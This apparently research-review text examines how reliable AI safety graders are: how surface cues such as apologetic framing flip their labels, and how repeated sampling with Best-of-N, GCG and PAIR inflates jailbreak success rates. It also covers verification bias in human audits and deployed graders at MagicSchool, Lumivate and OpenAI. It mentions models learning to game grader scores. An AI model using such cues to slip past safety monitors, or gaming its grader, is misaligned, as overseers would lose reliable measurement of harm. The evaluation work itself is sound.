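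The largest effects came from additions that also made a new claim, for example about the purpose of the answer. A critic could object that these additions changed more than style. Additions that changed only the tone had much smaller effects, averaging 2.1% on GPT-4o mini and 1.7% on Llama Guard 4.

Human checks mostly confirmed that the changed labels were mistakes. One author reviewed 100 changed labels, in both directions, and judged 90 to be grader errors. The other ten were supposed refusals that contained harmful detail. A second annotator, from the same laboratory but not an author, relabelled 40 items in the wider review and almost always agreed.

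Zhou and colleagues did not test frontier models, and the answers came from models two generations old. Their results show that some recent graders resist these particular additions, but they are weak evidence of how the same graders would perform against someone who kept trying new ones.

### How often a cue occurs

A large effect in an experiment can correspond to a small one in use, or the reverse. Write s for the grader's sensitivity without the cue, f for the share of its correct "harmful" labels that the cue changes, and c for the share of harmful outputs that contain the cue. Then

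added miss rate ≈ s × f × c

GPT-4o mini flagged 291 of the 300 harmful answers, so its s was 0.97. Its f was 0.199. Its miss rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points if 1% of harmful outputs in use contained the cue, and by nearly 10 points if half of them did.

These experiments measure s and f but not c, because the researchers added the cue themselves. Only a study of unaltered outputs can show how common the cue is, and the answer will differ between models. A model that often apologises before complying would produce more of these cases than one that either refuses or complies outright.

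c can also rise after a developer has checked the grader, for instance when an attacker adds the cue on purpose. Training may have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because a model that learns from a grader's scores has a reason to produce whatever raises them, including surface features.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

Surface cues matter most when a grader cannot assess the substance. Someone who doesn't know the right dose of a drug can still notice whether an answer about it sounds careful. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI graders have this problem when judging factual correctness.

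Krumdick and colleagues used 160 questions that finance professionals had written, along with reference answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set behind Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of agreement. GPT-4 had written the MT-Bench reference answers, and the researchers corrected the 15 of 40 that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers excluded the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

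Five of the six models then served as graders. Because they had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. In the main comparison, the grader saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. It worked without a reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with an expert's. These are the κ values for GPT-4o:

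| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's answer to consult, all five graders agreed less with experts on questions they had got wrong themselves. This held whether they compared pairs of answers or graded single answers, which is closer to how most safety graders work. On single answers, GPT-4o had a κ of 0.46 for questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 for the others. When given an expert's answer, three of the five graders agreed more with experts on single answers to the questions they had got wrong. GPT-4o was one of them, with a κ of 0.81 on those questions and 0.59 on the ones it had answered correctly.

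The two columns could also differ because questions that a model gets wrong are harder for everyone to mark. The difference between the rows is better evidence because the questions, answers and human labels stayed the same. Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer raised κ from 0.30 to 0.83. It could compare an answer with a correct solution, so its main problem had been not having one. However, the human experts had used the same reference answers, so part of the improvement may reflect that shared source, and a mistake in a reference could mislead both GPT-4o and the experts.

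The reference answer also has to be correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five graders together had a κ of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that humans had verified, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Graders were also more likely to accept their own incorrect answers than those of other models. A model that does not know a fact may answer a question incorrectly and then approve the same answer when grading it.

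Agreement on common items may not carry over to rare, high-stakes ones, because these often depend on specialist knowledge that the grader may lack, such as how two drugs interact or whether a legal deadline has passed.

The link is probably weaker for other kinds of harm. A grader can recognise instructions for building a weapon as dangerous without being able to tell whether they would work, but it needs more knowledge to spot harm that comes from a plausible error. *No Free Labels* also covers finance, mathematics and reasoning rather than safety.

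All five graders in the study date from 2024, and current models could answer many more of its questions. They would probably agree with the experts more often overall, and the remaining disagreements would probably be on questions they still get wrong. A later study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), fits this pattern but does not test it directly. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model were tested on an exam for members of Poland's public procurement appeals body. They scored well below what the examiners expected on the knowledge test, and another language model's grading differed substantially from the experts' marks.

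Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplying missing knowledge in a setting closer to safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, they asked 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label user requests as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 requests contained slang or references to events after July 2024, which the graders were unlikely to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. The benefit varied, and at least one grader did slightly worse. On a second set, in four other languages, explanations did not consistently improve scores, probably because most graders already knew the terms.

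### When the definition of harm changes

Alloula and colleagues also reversed the surface-cue experiments, keeping the request the same and changing the definition of "unsafe". A grader that followed its instructions would have to change some of its labels. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe.

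On the multilingual requests, the graders changed an average of 5% of their labels when they should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy under the original definition was about the same whether or not they were shown it. This suggests that their agreement with the human labels came mainly from the idea of safety they had learned in training, which happened to be close to the original definition.

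The graders were able to follow the new rules more often than they had. When the researchers kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the graders changed more than twice as many labels, though still fewer than the rules required.

A grader can therefore agree well with humans on a familiar policy and still fail to apply a developer's own rule about an unusual kind of harm. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with how well a grader adapted to a new definition, so agreement figures did not predict which graders were most prone to this failure.

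## Human audits of graders on jailbreak outputs

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed answers to see how graders would react. Other researchers asked people to label what models wrote under real attacks, then checked graders against those labels.

A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request, or to a model's settings, that gets the model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the rate is normally a share of requests rather than of attacks:

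attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer that the grader flags) / (all requests tested)

Collecting more answers per request therefore raises the success rate even if the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, without any jailbreak. With 50 answers per request, sampled with high randomness, the success rate was 83%. An earlier study with a different grader had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model.

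### The design of the "coin flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, contains an audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They attacked four open models, ranging from Google's Gemma 3 1B to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, with five methods:

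- **Direct prompting** repeats the request unchanged.
- **GCG** adds a string of text to the request and adjusts it step by step to make an agreeable reply more likely.
- **GCG-REINFORCE** does the same but uses a grader's scores to guide the adjustments.
- **Best-of-N** makes small random changes to the characters in the request, collects up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that a grader considers most likely to be harmful.
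- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the request in response to the target's earlier answers.

The StrongREJECT grader then scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves. The other 4,272 labels came through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, from people who had first passed a ten-item quiz. Labels ranged from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful.

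By that standard, 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs were harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The correct figures mean nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. This is arguably the audit's most informative result, although StrongREJECT is not among the four graders the paper sets out to evaluate.

### Accuracy near chance

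Those four are Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text of *A Coin Flip for Safety* and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy varied with the target model. On answers to direct prompting, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B.

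No cut-off would have made JailJudge a good grader of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs. JailJudge gives each output a score, and its user chooses the cut-off above which an output counts as harmful. A grader can have low accuracy just because its cut-off is in the wrong place. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge's area ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

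### How repeated sampling collects false alarms

A request counts as a success if the grader flags any of the answers to it. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless answers is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grader that is wrong on 1% of harmless answers. With 50 answers per request, it would report a success rate of 39.5% for a model that never complied. Best-of-N can collect 10,000 answers per request, in which case a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests. By the rule of three, showing that a grader's false alarm rate is that low would take about 30,000 harmless answers with no false alarms. Real false alarms probably cluster on certain requests, which would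 reduce the number of requests affected, but a grader that does well on single answers can still be unfit for grading many answers per request.

Some of the extra successes are real, however. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their grading methods. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's written instructions. One of the researchers read the answers and judged that about 42% of the requests had produced at least one real success. This was one person's informal reading, but it suggests that asking repeatedly produced many real successes as well as many false ones.

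### Correcting the success rate for precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes correcting for false alarms by multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the grader's precision. In the paper's example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The researchers conclude that some apparent progress in attacks may come from exploiting graders' mistakes.

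Multiplying by precision deals with only one kind of error. For single outputs, the full relationship is

share harmful = (share flagged × precision) + (share passed × share of passed outputs that are harmful)

The correction leaves out the second term, which covers the harm that the grader missed. The figures in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) show how much this can matter. Gao tested four graders on the 596 outputs in HarmBench's validation set, about 45% of which human majorities had labelled harmful. The last two columns follow from the published rates.

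| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Share of outputs flagged | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction brings the HarmBench classifier's rate close to the human figure because that grader misses very little harm. It barely changes the rates for the two Qwen models, which miss most of the harm, and it moves Phi-3.5-mini's rate further from the human figure. Gao recommends that every paper report the corrected rate alongside the raw one, but notes that the correction does not fix low sensitivity. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the correction after an audit in which the grader labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals,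 so low sensitivity matters less there.

Precision also describes single outputs, while the success rate counts requests. If a grader with a precision of 22% flags five answers to one request, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is harmful is 71%. Multiplying the success rate by 22% would then correct far too much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore advises researchers to collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But a grader that misreads one answer to a request will often misread similar ones, so the true chance is probably between 22% and 71%.

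### Verification bias

Accuracy near chance is hard to reconcile with earlier checks, such as Gao's test, in which the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human majority on 90.1% of outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the decline to distribution shift across attacks, target models and topics. This may well explain part of it, but the way the researchers chose outputs for labelling could produce a gap this large without any shift.

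Medical researchers call the problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes described it in 1983. It arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men who score above a threshold, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. When only people with positive results get the definitive examination, the test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

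StrongREJECT's score played the part of the blood test in the jailbreak audit. Nobody labelled the outputs it passed, so the audit cannot show how much harm it missed. The same selection also distorts the results of the other four graders if they tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT. A hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs shows how:

| Outputs | Number | Flagged by a second grader |
|---|---|---|
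| Harmful, flagged by the first grader | 270 | 240 |
| Harmful, passed by the first grader | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless, flagged by the first grader | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harmless, passed by the first grader | 8,700 | 100 |

The second grader is right on 90.5% of all 10,000 outputs. If people label only the outputs the first grader flagged, and researchers then balance the sample, the second grader's accuracy falls to 54%. Its false alarm rate rises from 9% to 80%, and its sensitivity rises from 83% to 89%. Neither accuracy figure is a good guide to its usefulness, because 78% of all its flags would be false alarms.

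The audit therefore measures how well four graders separate harmful from harmless outputs among those another grader had already flagged. It does not measure their accuracy on all of an attack's outputs, or how often they miss harm. This limit undermines the paper's broader claim that graders in adversarial evaluations do only slightly better than a coin flip.

The researchers had a practical reason for the design, since most jailbreak attempts fail and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. Flagged outputs are also the right ones to examine when checking whether reported successes are real. Begg and Greenes devised a correction for verification bias, which estimates the number of cases among unexamined people from the proportion among examined people with the same test result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an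 extension to several tests. But the correction works only if some people with negative results were also examined, so it would have required human labels for a sample of the outputs that StrongREJECT passed. Even then, such methods are inadequate when there are few missed cases, according to the full title of the prostate cancer paper.

The filter also affects the audit's finding that human raters judged outputs from late in an attack no more harmful than outputs from early on. The researchers acknowledge that StrongREJECT had probably removed many of the refusals. If an attack works mainly by turning refusals into compliance, a sample with few refusals would not show the increase in harmfulness.

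### What the human labels counted

The labellers rated whether a model complied, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. The 22% figure therefore probably overstates how many flagged outputs contained usable harmful content, and StrongREJECT's precision for such content would be even lower. For the other graders, the effect could go either way. For example, a grader that looks for practical detail would be marked wrong for not flagging an answer that complied but was useless.

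Errors in the labels could also have lowered the graders' scores, but errors at the rate found on review cannot explain accuracy in the fifties. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. If 5% of all labels were wrong, and every error was a harmless output labelled harmful, about 330 of the 1,437 harmful labels would be mistaken. A perfect grader would still have scored about 88% on the balanced set.

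A more serious limit is the choice of graders. All four are specialised safety models from 2024, and the HarmBench classifier is based on Llama 2. The researchers left out general-purpose frontier models, which many developers now use as graders.

### When graders agree with one another

Agreement among several graders is not enough to show that a label is correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement with a concordance score, which is 1 when all four graders give the same label and 0 when they split two against two. On several requests the score was close to 1 although the graders were consistently wrong. Averaging the graders' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

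The researchers then held out each grader in turn and looked at the outputs that all the others had mislabelled. The held-out grader was right on 17–30% of these, compared with a little over half of the whole balanced set. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the same outputs are hard for different graders.

A shared tendency to flag too much may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Suppose that four graders each flag 80% of outputs at random. Any three of them will all be wrong on 51% of harmless outputs but on fewer than 1% of harmful ones. Nearly all the outputs that three graders get wrong are therefore harmless, and the fourth will be right on only about 21% of them. This could produce figures like those in the paper even if no output were especially difficult. A majority vote would fail whether the graders flag too much or struggle with the same difficult outputs.

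Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much information a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made them right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative on this task, though much less than the number of graders suggests. The items had nothing to do with harm, and Kohli deliberately included many that people dispute.

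Frontier models can also disagree sharply about jailbreaks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), four frontier graders labeled 58% to 67% of the same 6,840 attempts harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% harmful. The four graders' agreement does not by itself show that Gemini was wrong.

### Keeping only the requests that are easy to judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes ReliableBench as a remedy, which keeps the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%. This is higher than the overall average only because the benchmark leaves out the 59 requests on which the graders did worse. If each request counts equally, average accuracy on those 59 was between 41% and 48%, depending on which of the paper's two overall figures is correct.

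Some of the gain is probably luck. The balanced set has about 27 outputs per request, so the accuracy estimate for each request is noisy, and choosing the best 41 of 100 noisy estimates raises the average even if all the requests are equally hard. By a rough calculation, this could account for several of the 13 to 17 points. The researchers show that the ranking of requests is fairly consistent across attacks and target models, but new human labels would be a stronger test.

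ReliableBench may be useful for comparing two attacks, since a small, clean set of requests can be better for that than a large, noisy one. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe, because being hard to grade does not make the excluded requests less dangerous, and a developer who tested only on the other 41 would learn nothing about them. The paper also releases JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 outputs that at most one of the four graders labelled correctly. Developers can use it to look for weaknesses in a new grader, though accuracy on it would be weak evidence of accuracy in general.

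### Audits of newer graders

Newer graders look better in audits that include outputs the grader passed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six grading methods on two sets of human labels, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B for every method that needs a general-purpose model. One set contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them explicit refusals. Humans had labelled 73 of them (22%) successful jailbreaks, the same share as in the coin flip audit. When the Qwen model applied StrongREJECT's written instructions, its grades matched the human labels on 93% of these answers. The published figures imply a precision of about 81% and a sensitivity of about 89%, so removing refusals does not by itself reduce graders to guessing.

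A grader that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate on that set, so high accuracy did not always mean a grader was good. The method from JailbreakBench reached 85.5% accuracy, but only 65% of its flags were correct.

One grader can also agree with humans more often than another and still miss just as much harm. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with a majority of three experts on 92% of outputs, while a keyword search agreed on 62%. Both missed 13.2% of the successful jailbreaks, so GPT-4 agreed more often only because it raised fewer false alarms.

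The choice of grader model matters as much as the instructions. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave the same simple instructions to three grader models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%, although part of the gap may reflect differences between runs, since each grader also guided its own run of the attack. A general-purpose model does not always beat a specialised one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 outputs that deliberately included many on which graders disagreed. Human raters classed 108 of them as ambiguous. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard, a specialised model, 102 times.

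The audit closest to current high-stakes use comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation FAR.AI. The team tested jailbreaks on frontier models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. Their grader uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and flags an answer only if all three scores are high enough. Members of the organisation's red team, who were not specialists in these weapons, labelled 600 flagged and unflagged answers. The grader agreed with them on 89.0%. Its false alarm rate was 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and about a third of successful biology jailbreaks.

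Even these figures may be too favourable. The researchers relabelled only the answers on which grader and human had disagreed, which could raise agreement but not lower it. They also selected 400 of the 600 answers so that the grader had flagged about half, all from the two models that were easier to jailbreak. The published rates imply that humans found a successful jailbreak in roughly 28% of the unflagged answers among those 400. If the grader flagged only a quarter of all attempts on those two models, its sensitivity there would be about 53% rather than 76%. This selection is a milder form of verification bias, which the researchers could correct by weighting the answers, because they labelled both flagged and unflagged ones.

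The misses matter for the leaderboard because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if the grader flags answers to at least 75% of the requests in one field. A few false alarms can't reach that threshold, so the rule avoids the problem with Best-of-N. But if the grader misses 23.6% of successes regardless of the jailbreak, a jailbreak must work on about 98% of requests to reach 75% on average. In biology, where the grader misses a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would be flagged on only 67% of requests on average. Some jailbreaks did pass the test in biology, so the misses must fall unevenly. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that the ranking of models is unaffected because error rates were similar across models.

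## What deployed graders catch and miss

Audits and experiments test graders on outputs that researchers have selected. A deployed grader labels whatever comes in, and the company running it can count the flags, check how many are correct and track whether that share changes over time. The company rarely learns how many harmful outputs the grader missed, because staff usually read only the flagged ones. MagicSchool, Lumivate and OpenAI have each published details of a system they run.

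### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners, student chatbots and writing feedback. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 AI graders that each check the tools' outputs for one kind of failure. Four, which the company classes as critical, check for mishandled student safety, encouragement of emotional attachment to the chatbot, discriminatory framing and factual errors. The other 17 cover faults such as flattery, shallow explanations and answers that break off. Staff use the graders' results to help decide what to fix in the products. A separate moderation system alerts teachers to worrying student messages in real time.

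Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million evaluations and recorded 140,000 failures. A second language model then re-examined every recorded failure and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong. It did not re-examine the other 2.36 million evaluations, so this check gives no information about failures the graders missed.

The graders were also unstable. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy grader, the share of outputs that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff spent time establishing that the change was in the grader rather than the products. A comparison with human labels made the week before would no longer have applied to the upgraded grader.

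The team made three changes. Most graders now run up to five times on each output and flag it only if every run fails it. The team chose a model for each grader from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also softened the rubrics. Some now have the grader pass an output if the violation is a judgement call, and others if the fault affects only part of the response.

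To measure the effect, the team ran the old and new graders on 2,482 synthetic test cases with answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several graders can flag the same answer. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates for each grader.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Flags from the four critical graders | 103 | 10 |

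The false alarms had little to do with safety. Four graders, which checked for shallow reasoning, AI-sounding prose, weak arguments and reading level, produced more than three-quarters of the original flags. Most of the confirmed failures weren't about safety either. Of the 43 in the second audit, 30 were answers that were cut off or had broken formatting, and about five were mathematical errors. All the other graders together, including the critical ones, accounted for only about eight, so the 49% figure doesn't estimate precision on harmful outputs.

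The number of confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43 although the answers stayed the same. At least 19 of the 43 must therefore be failures that the old graders missed or that the first audit wrongly dismissed. The audits may differ in accuracy, because fixed rules settled many of the 4,002 original flags, while people checked all 88 later flags by hand. If both audits were equally accurate, the old graders caught at most 24 of at least 43 real failures (56%), despite raising almost 4,000 false alarms. The published totals do not show how many of the original 24 the new graders still catch.

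Other choices favour the new graders. The team tuned them on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement. It also left out five graders that check whether a tool follows its instructions, because even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases. The same team built the system and keeps the full rubrics and severe test cases private.

### What the severe test set can show

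Cutting flags by 98% could easily have made the graders miss serious failures. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 synthetic examples of unmistakable failures, between 12 and 79 for each grader. Before the changes, individual graders caught between 73% and 100% of their examples, and afterwards all 21 graders caught all of theirs.

The 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 73.5% for a grader that caught all 12 of its examples and 95.4% for the student safety grader, which caught all 79.

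These bounds account only for chance, but the team also used the examples to choose the graders. It rejected any version of a critical grader that missed an example, so a critical grader had to score 100% to be deployed. The team also dropped cases on which language models and human reviewers disagreed, except those on student safety and discrimination. This filtering probably removed some of the failures that are hardest for graders to detect. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and present the result as a check that obvious failures still trigger a flag, rather than as an estimate of sensitivity.

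The set also cannot reveal the main drawback of softer rubrics. Telling a grader to pass judgement calls should not change its verdict on an unmistakable failure, but it may well change its verdict on an answer to a student who only hints at being suicidal. In one of the 2,482 test cases, a student working on an assignment mentioned writing a note the night before and not doing anything with it. The chatbot answered the academic question and ignored the rest. Some candidate versions of the student safety grader passed that answer. The team was able to reject those versions only because a person had read the answer and recognised the failure.

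Many of the graders read only the AI's answer, which cuts costs but prevents them from detecting harm that depends on the user's message.

Earlier versions of the test set included random samples of real outputs, but the team stopped using them because real failures were too rare to affect the results. Synthetic cases are a sensible replacement for tuning a grader, but they cannot show how many failures it misses in real use. MagicSchool relies on user reports to find new kinds of failure.

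### The cost of unanimous verdicts

If a single run of a grader catches a harmful output with probability s, and the runs are independent, then k runs will all catch it with probability

sᵏ

| Sensitivity of one run | Three runs, all must flag | Five runs, all must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

False alarms fall much faster. With independent runs, a false alarm rate of 5% would drop to about 0.01% with three runs.

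However, repeated runs of one model with one rubric are far from independent. When the team changed three of the critical graders from one run to three without altering their rubrics, the number of flags fell by only about 40%. At these graders' low initial flag rates, independent false alarms would have almost disappeared, so most of the flags must have recurred on every run. The suicide-risk graders in the VERA-MH study were similarly consistent from run to run. Requiring unanimity therefore reduces sensitivity less than the table suggests, but it also removes fewer false alarms.

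Requiring unanimous flags across repeated runs lowers sensitivity on the outputs that the grader flags inconsistently. Suppose a grader always flags 90% of harmful outputs and flags the other 10% half the time. Its overall sensitivity falls only slightly, from 0.95 with one run to 0.91 with three unanimous runs and 0.90 with five, but the share of the inconsistent group that it catches falls from 50% to 12.5% with three runs and 3% with five. If that group consists mainly of subtle harm, the grader has almost stopped detecting subtle harm.

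MagicSchool keeps a lower-priority list of outputs that got different results across runs, and staff could recover some of these cases from it. But to save money, the system stops at the first run that passes an output, so an output that passes on the first run looks the same as one that every run would have passed. In the example above, half of the inconsistent group would pass on the first run and never reach the list.

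Rohlfs and colleagues flag an output only if every run flags it. They defend this rule by arguing that analysts' time is scarce and that their graders do not control what passes between students and the chatbot. They say the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. Where a miss does far more damage than a false alarm, it may be better to flag an output if any run flags it, though this would produce more false alarms.

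### A quality gate that flagged nothing

A grader can also detect a problem that never reaches anyone. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. All three work at Lumivate, whose system they tested. The agent is in commercial use, but the conversations came from an automated test loop, not live customers.

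After each conversation, an AI grader gives three pass-or-fail grades for whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the service. The grader can also note a suspected bug. A separate quality gate then decides whether the conversation passes overall.

The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review found 23 defects. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not reply or breaks a fixed rule in the code, and it does not use the grader's scores. Its result is therefore weak evidence of whether a language model can recognise these defects.

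The grader wrote a note on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the contents of the order or with the step where the customer confirms it, but the grader recorded 113 of the 114 as failures of brand tone. None of the 125 notes led the gate to fail a conversation.

The grader used the wrong category because it had no suitable one. People had identified 30 recurring problems across the tests, and half fell outside the three categories. Eight concerned the agent losing track of the order, three concerned safeguards such as the confirmation step, two concerned recovery after a misunderstanding, and two concerned safety, including allergens. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the order, mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would have checked the order for dairy first. The test system filed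 this kind of failure under brand tone, so a manager reading the scores would have seen a style problem.

The usual check against human ratings could miss this fault too. Human raters using the same three categories would also have nowhere to record an allergy problem. They might agree closely with the grader on tone while neither set of labels showed the safety failure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detected the defects but the system discarded its findings. This is plausible, but nobody checked the grader's notes against defects that people had confirmed. Two people labelled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%). The grader wrote notes on 57% of the larger set. If the two sets are similar, about two-thirds of its notes concerned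 conversations in which neither person would have found a defect. Some of those notes may still be right, because in seven of the eight conversations on which the two people disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect. Even so, if the notes were connected directly to the gate, which currently flags nothing, most of its flags might be false alarms.

The "one in five" in the paper's title also needs careful reading. People identified nine recurring patterns of failure in a batch of 31 conversations, and the paper reports that the gate caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). But the gate flagged nothing in a set of 100 conversations that includes those 31, so the two patterns presumably came from the log of low scores. The 22% can't be meaningfully averaged with the zero out of 23, because the first counts patterns and the second counts individual defects. The 23 defects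 also rest on one analyst's review, and the test loop deliberately produced many long, complicated orders, which the gate handles worst.

The numbers are too small to estimate how often graders fail in this way elsewhere, but the mechanism is clear without statistics. A gate cannot act on a warning it has no way to receive, and when it flags nothing, no formula can recover the true defect rate from its flags.

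A safety classifier also misses harmful chats when it isn't run on them, however well it agrees with human labels. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

### Rare conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a rare public estimate of how often people in crisis use a large chatbot. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the 2025 rate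 still held, about 1.5 million people a week would have such conversations.

These figures cover users' messages. OpenAI gives no figure for harmful replies to such messages, but they must be a smaller share of all outputs, since many of the replies are appropriate.

OpenAI says its system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations, a trade-off between precision and recall (sensitivity). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000.

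At this prevalence, even a low false alarm rate distorts the count. If a system caught 80% of such messages, the share it flagged would be about eleven times the true figure with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and almost twice the true figure with a rate of 0.01%. An estimate as low as 0.01% therefore requires an extremely low false alarm rate or a correction for false alarms. The announcement gives no error rates but includes a warning that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

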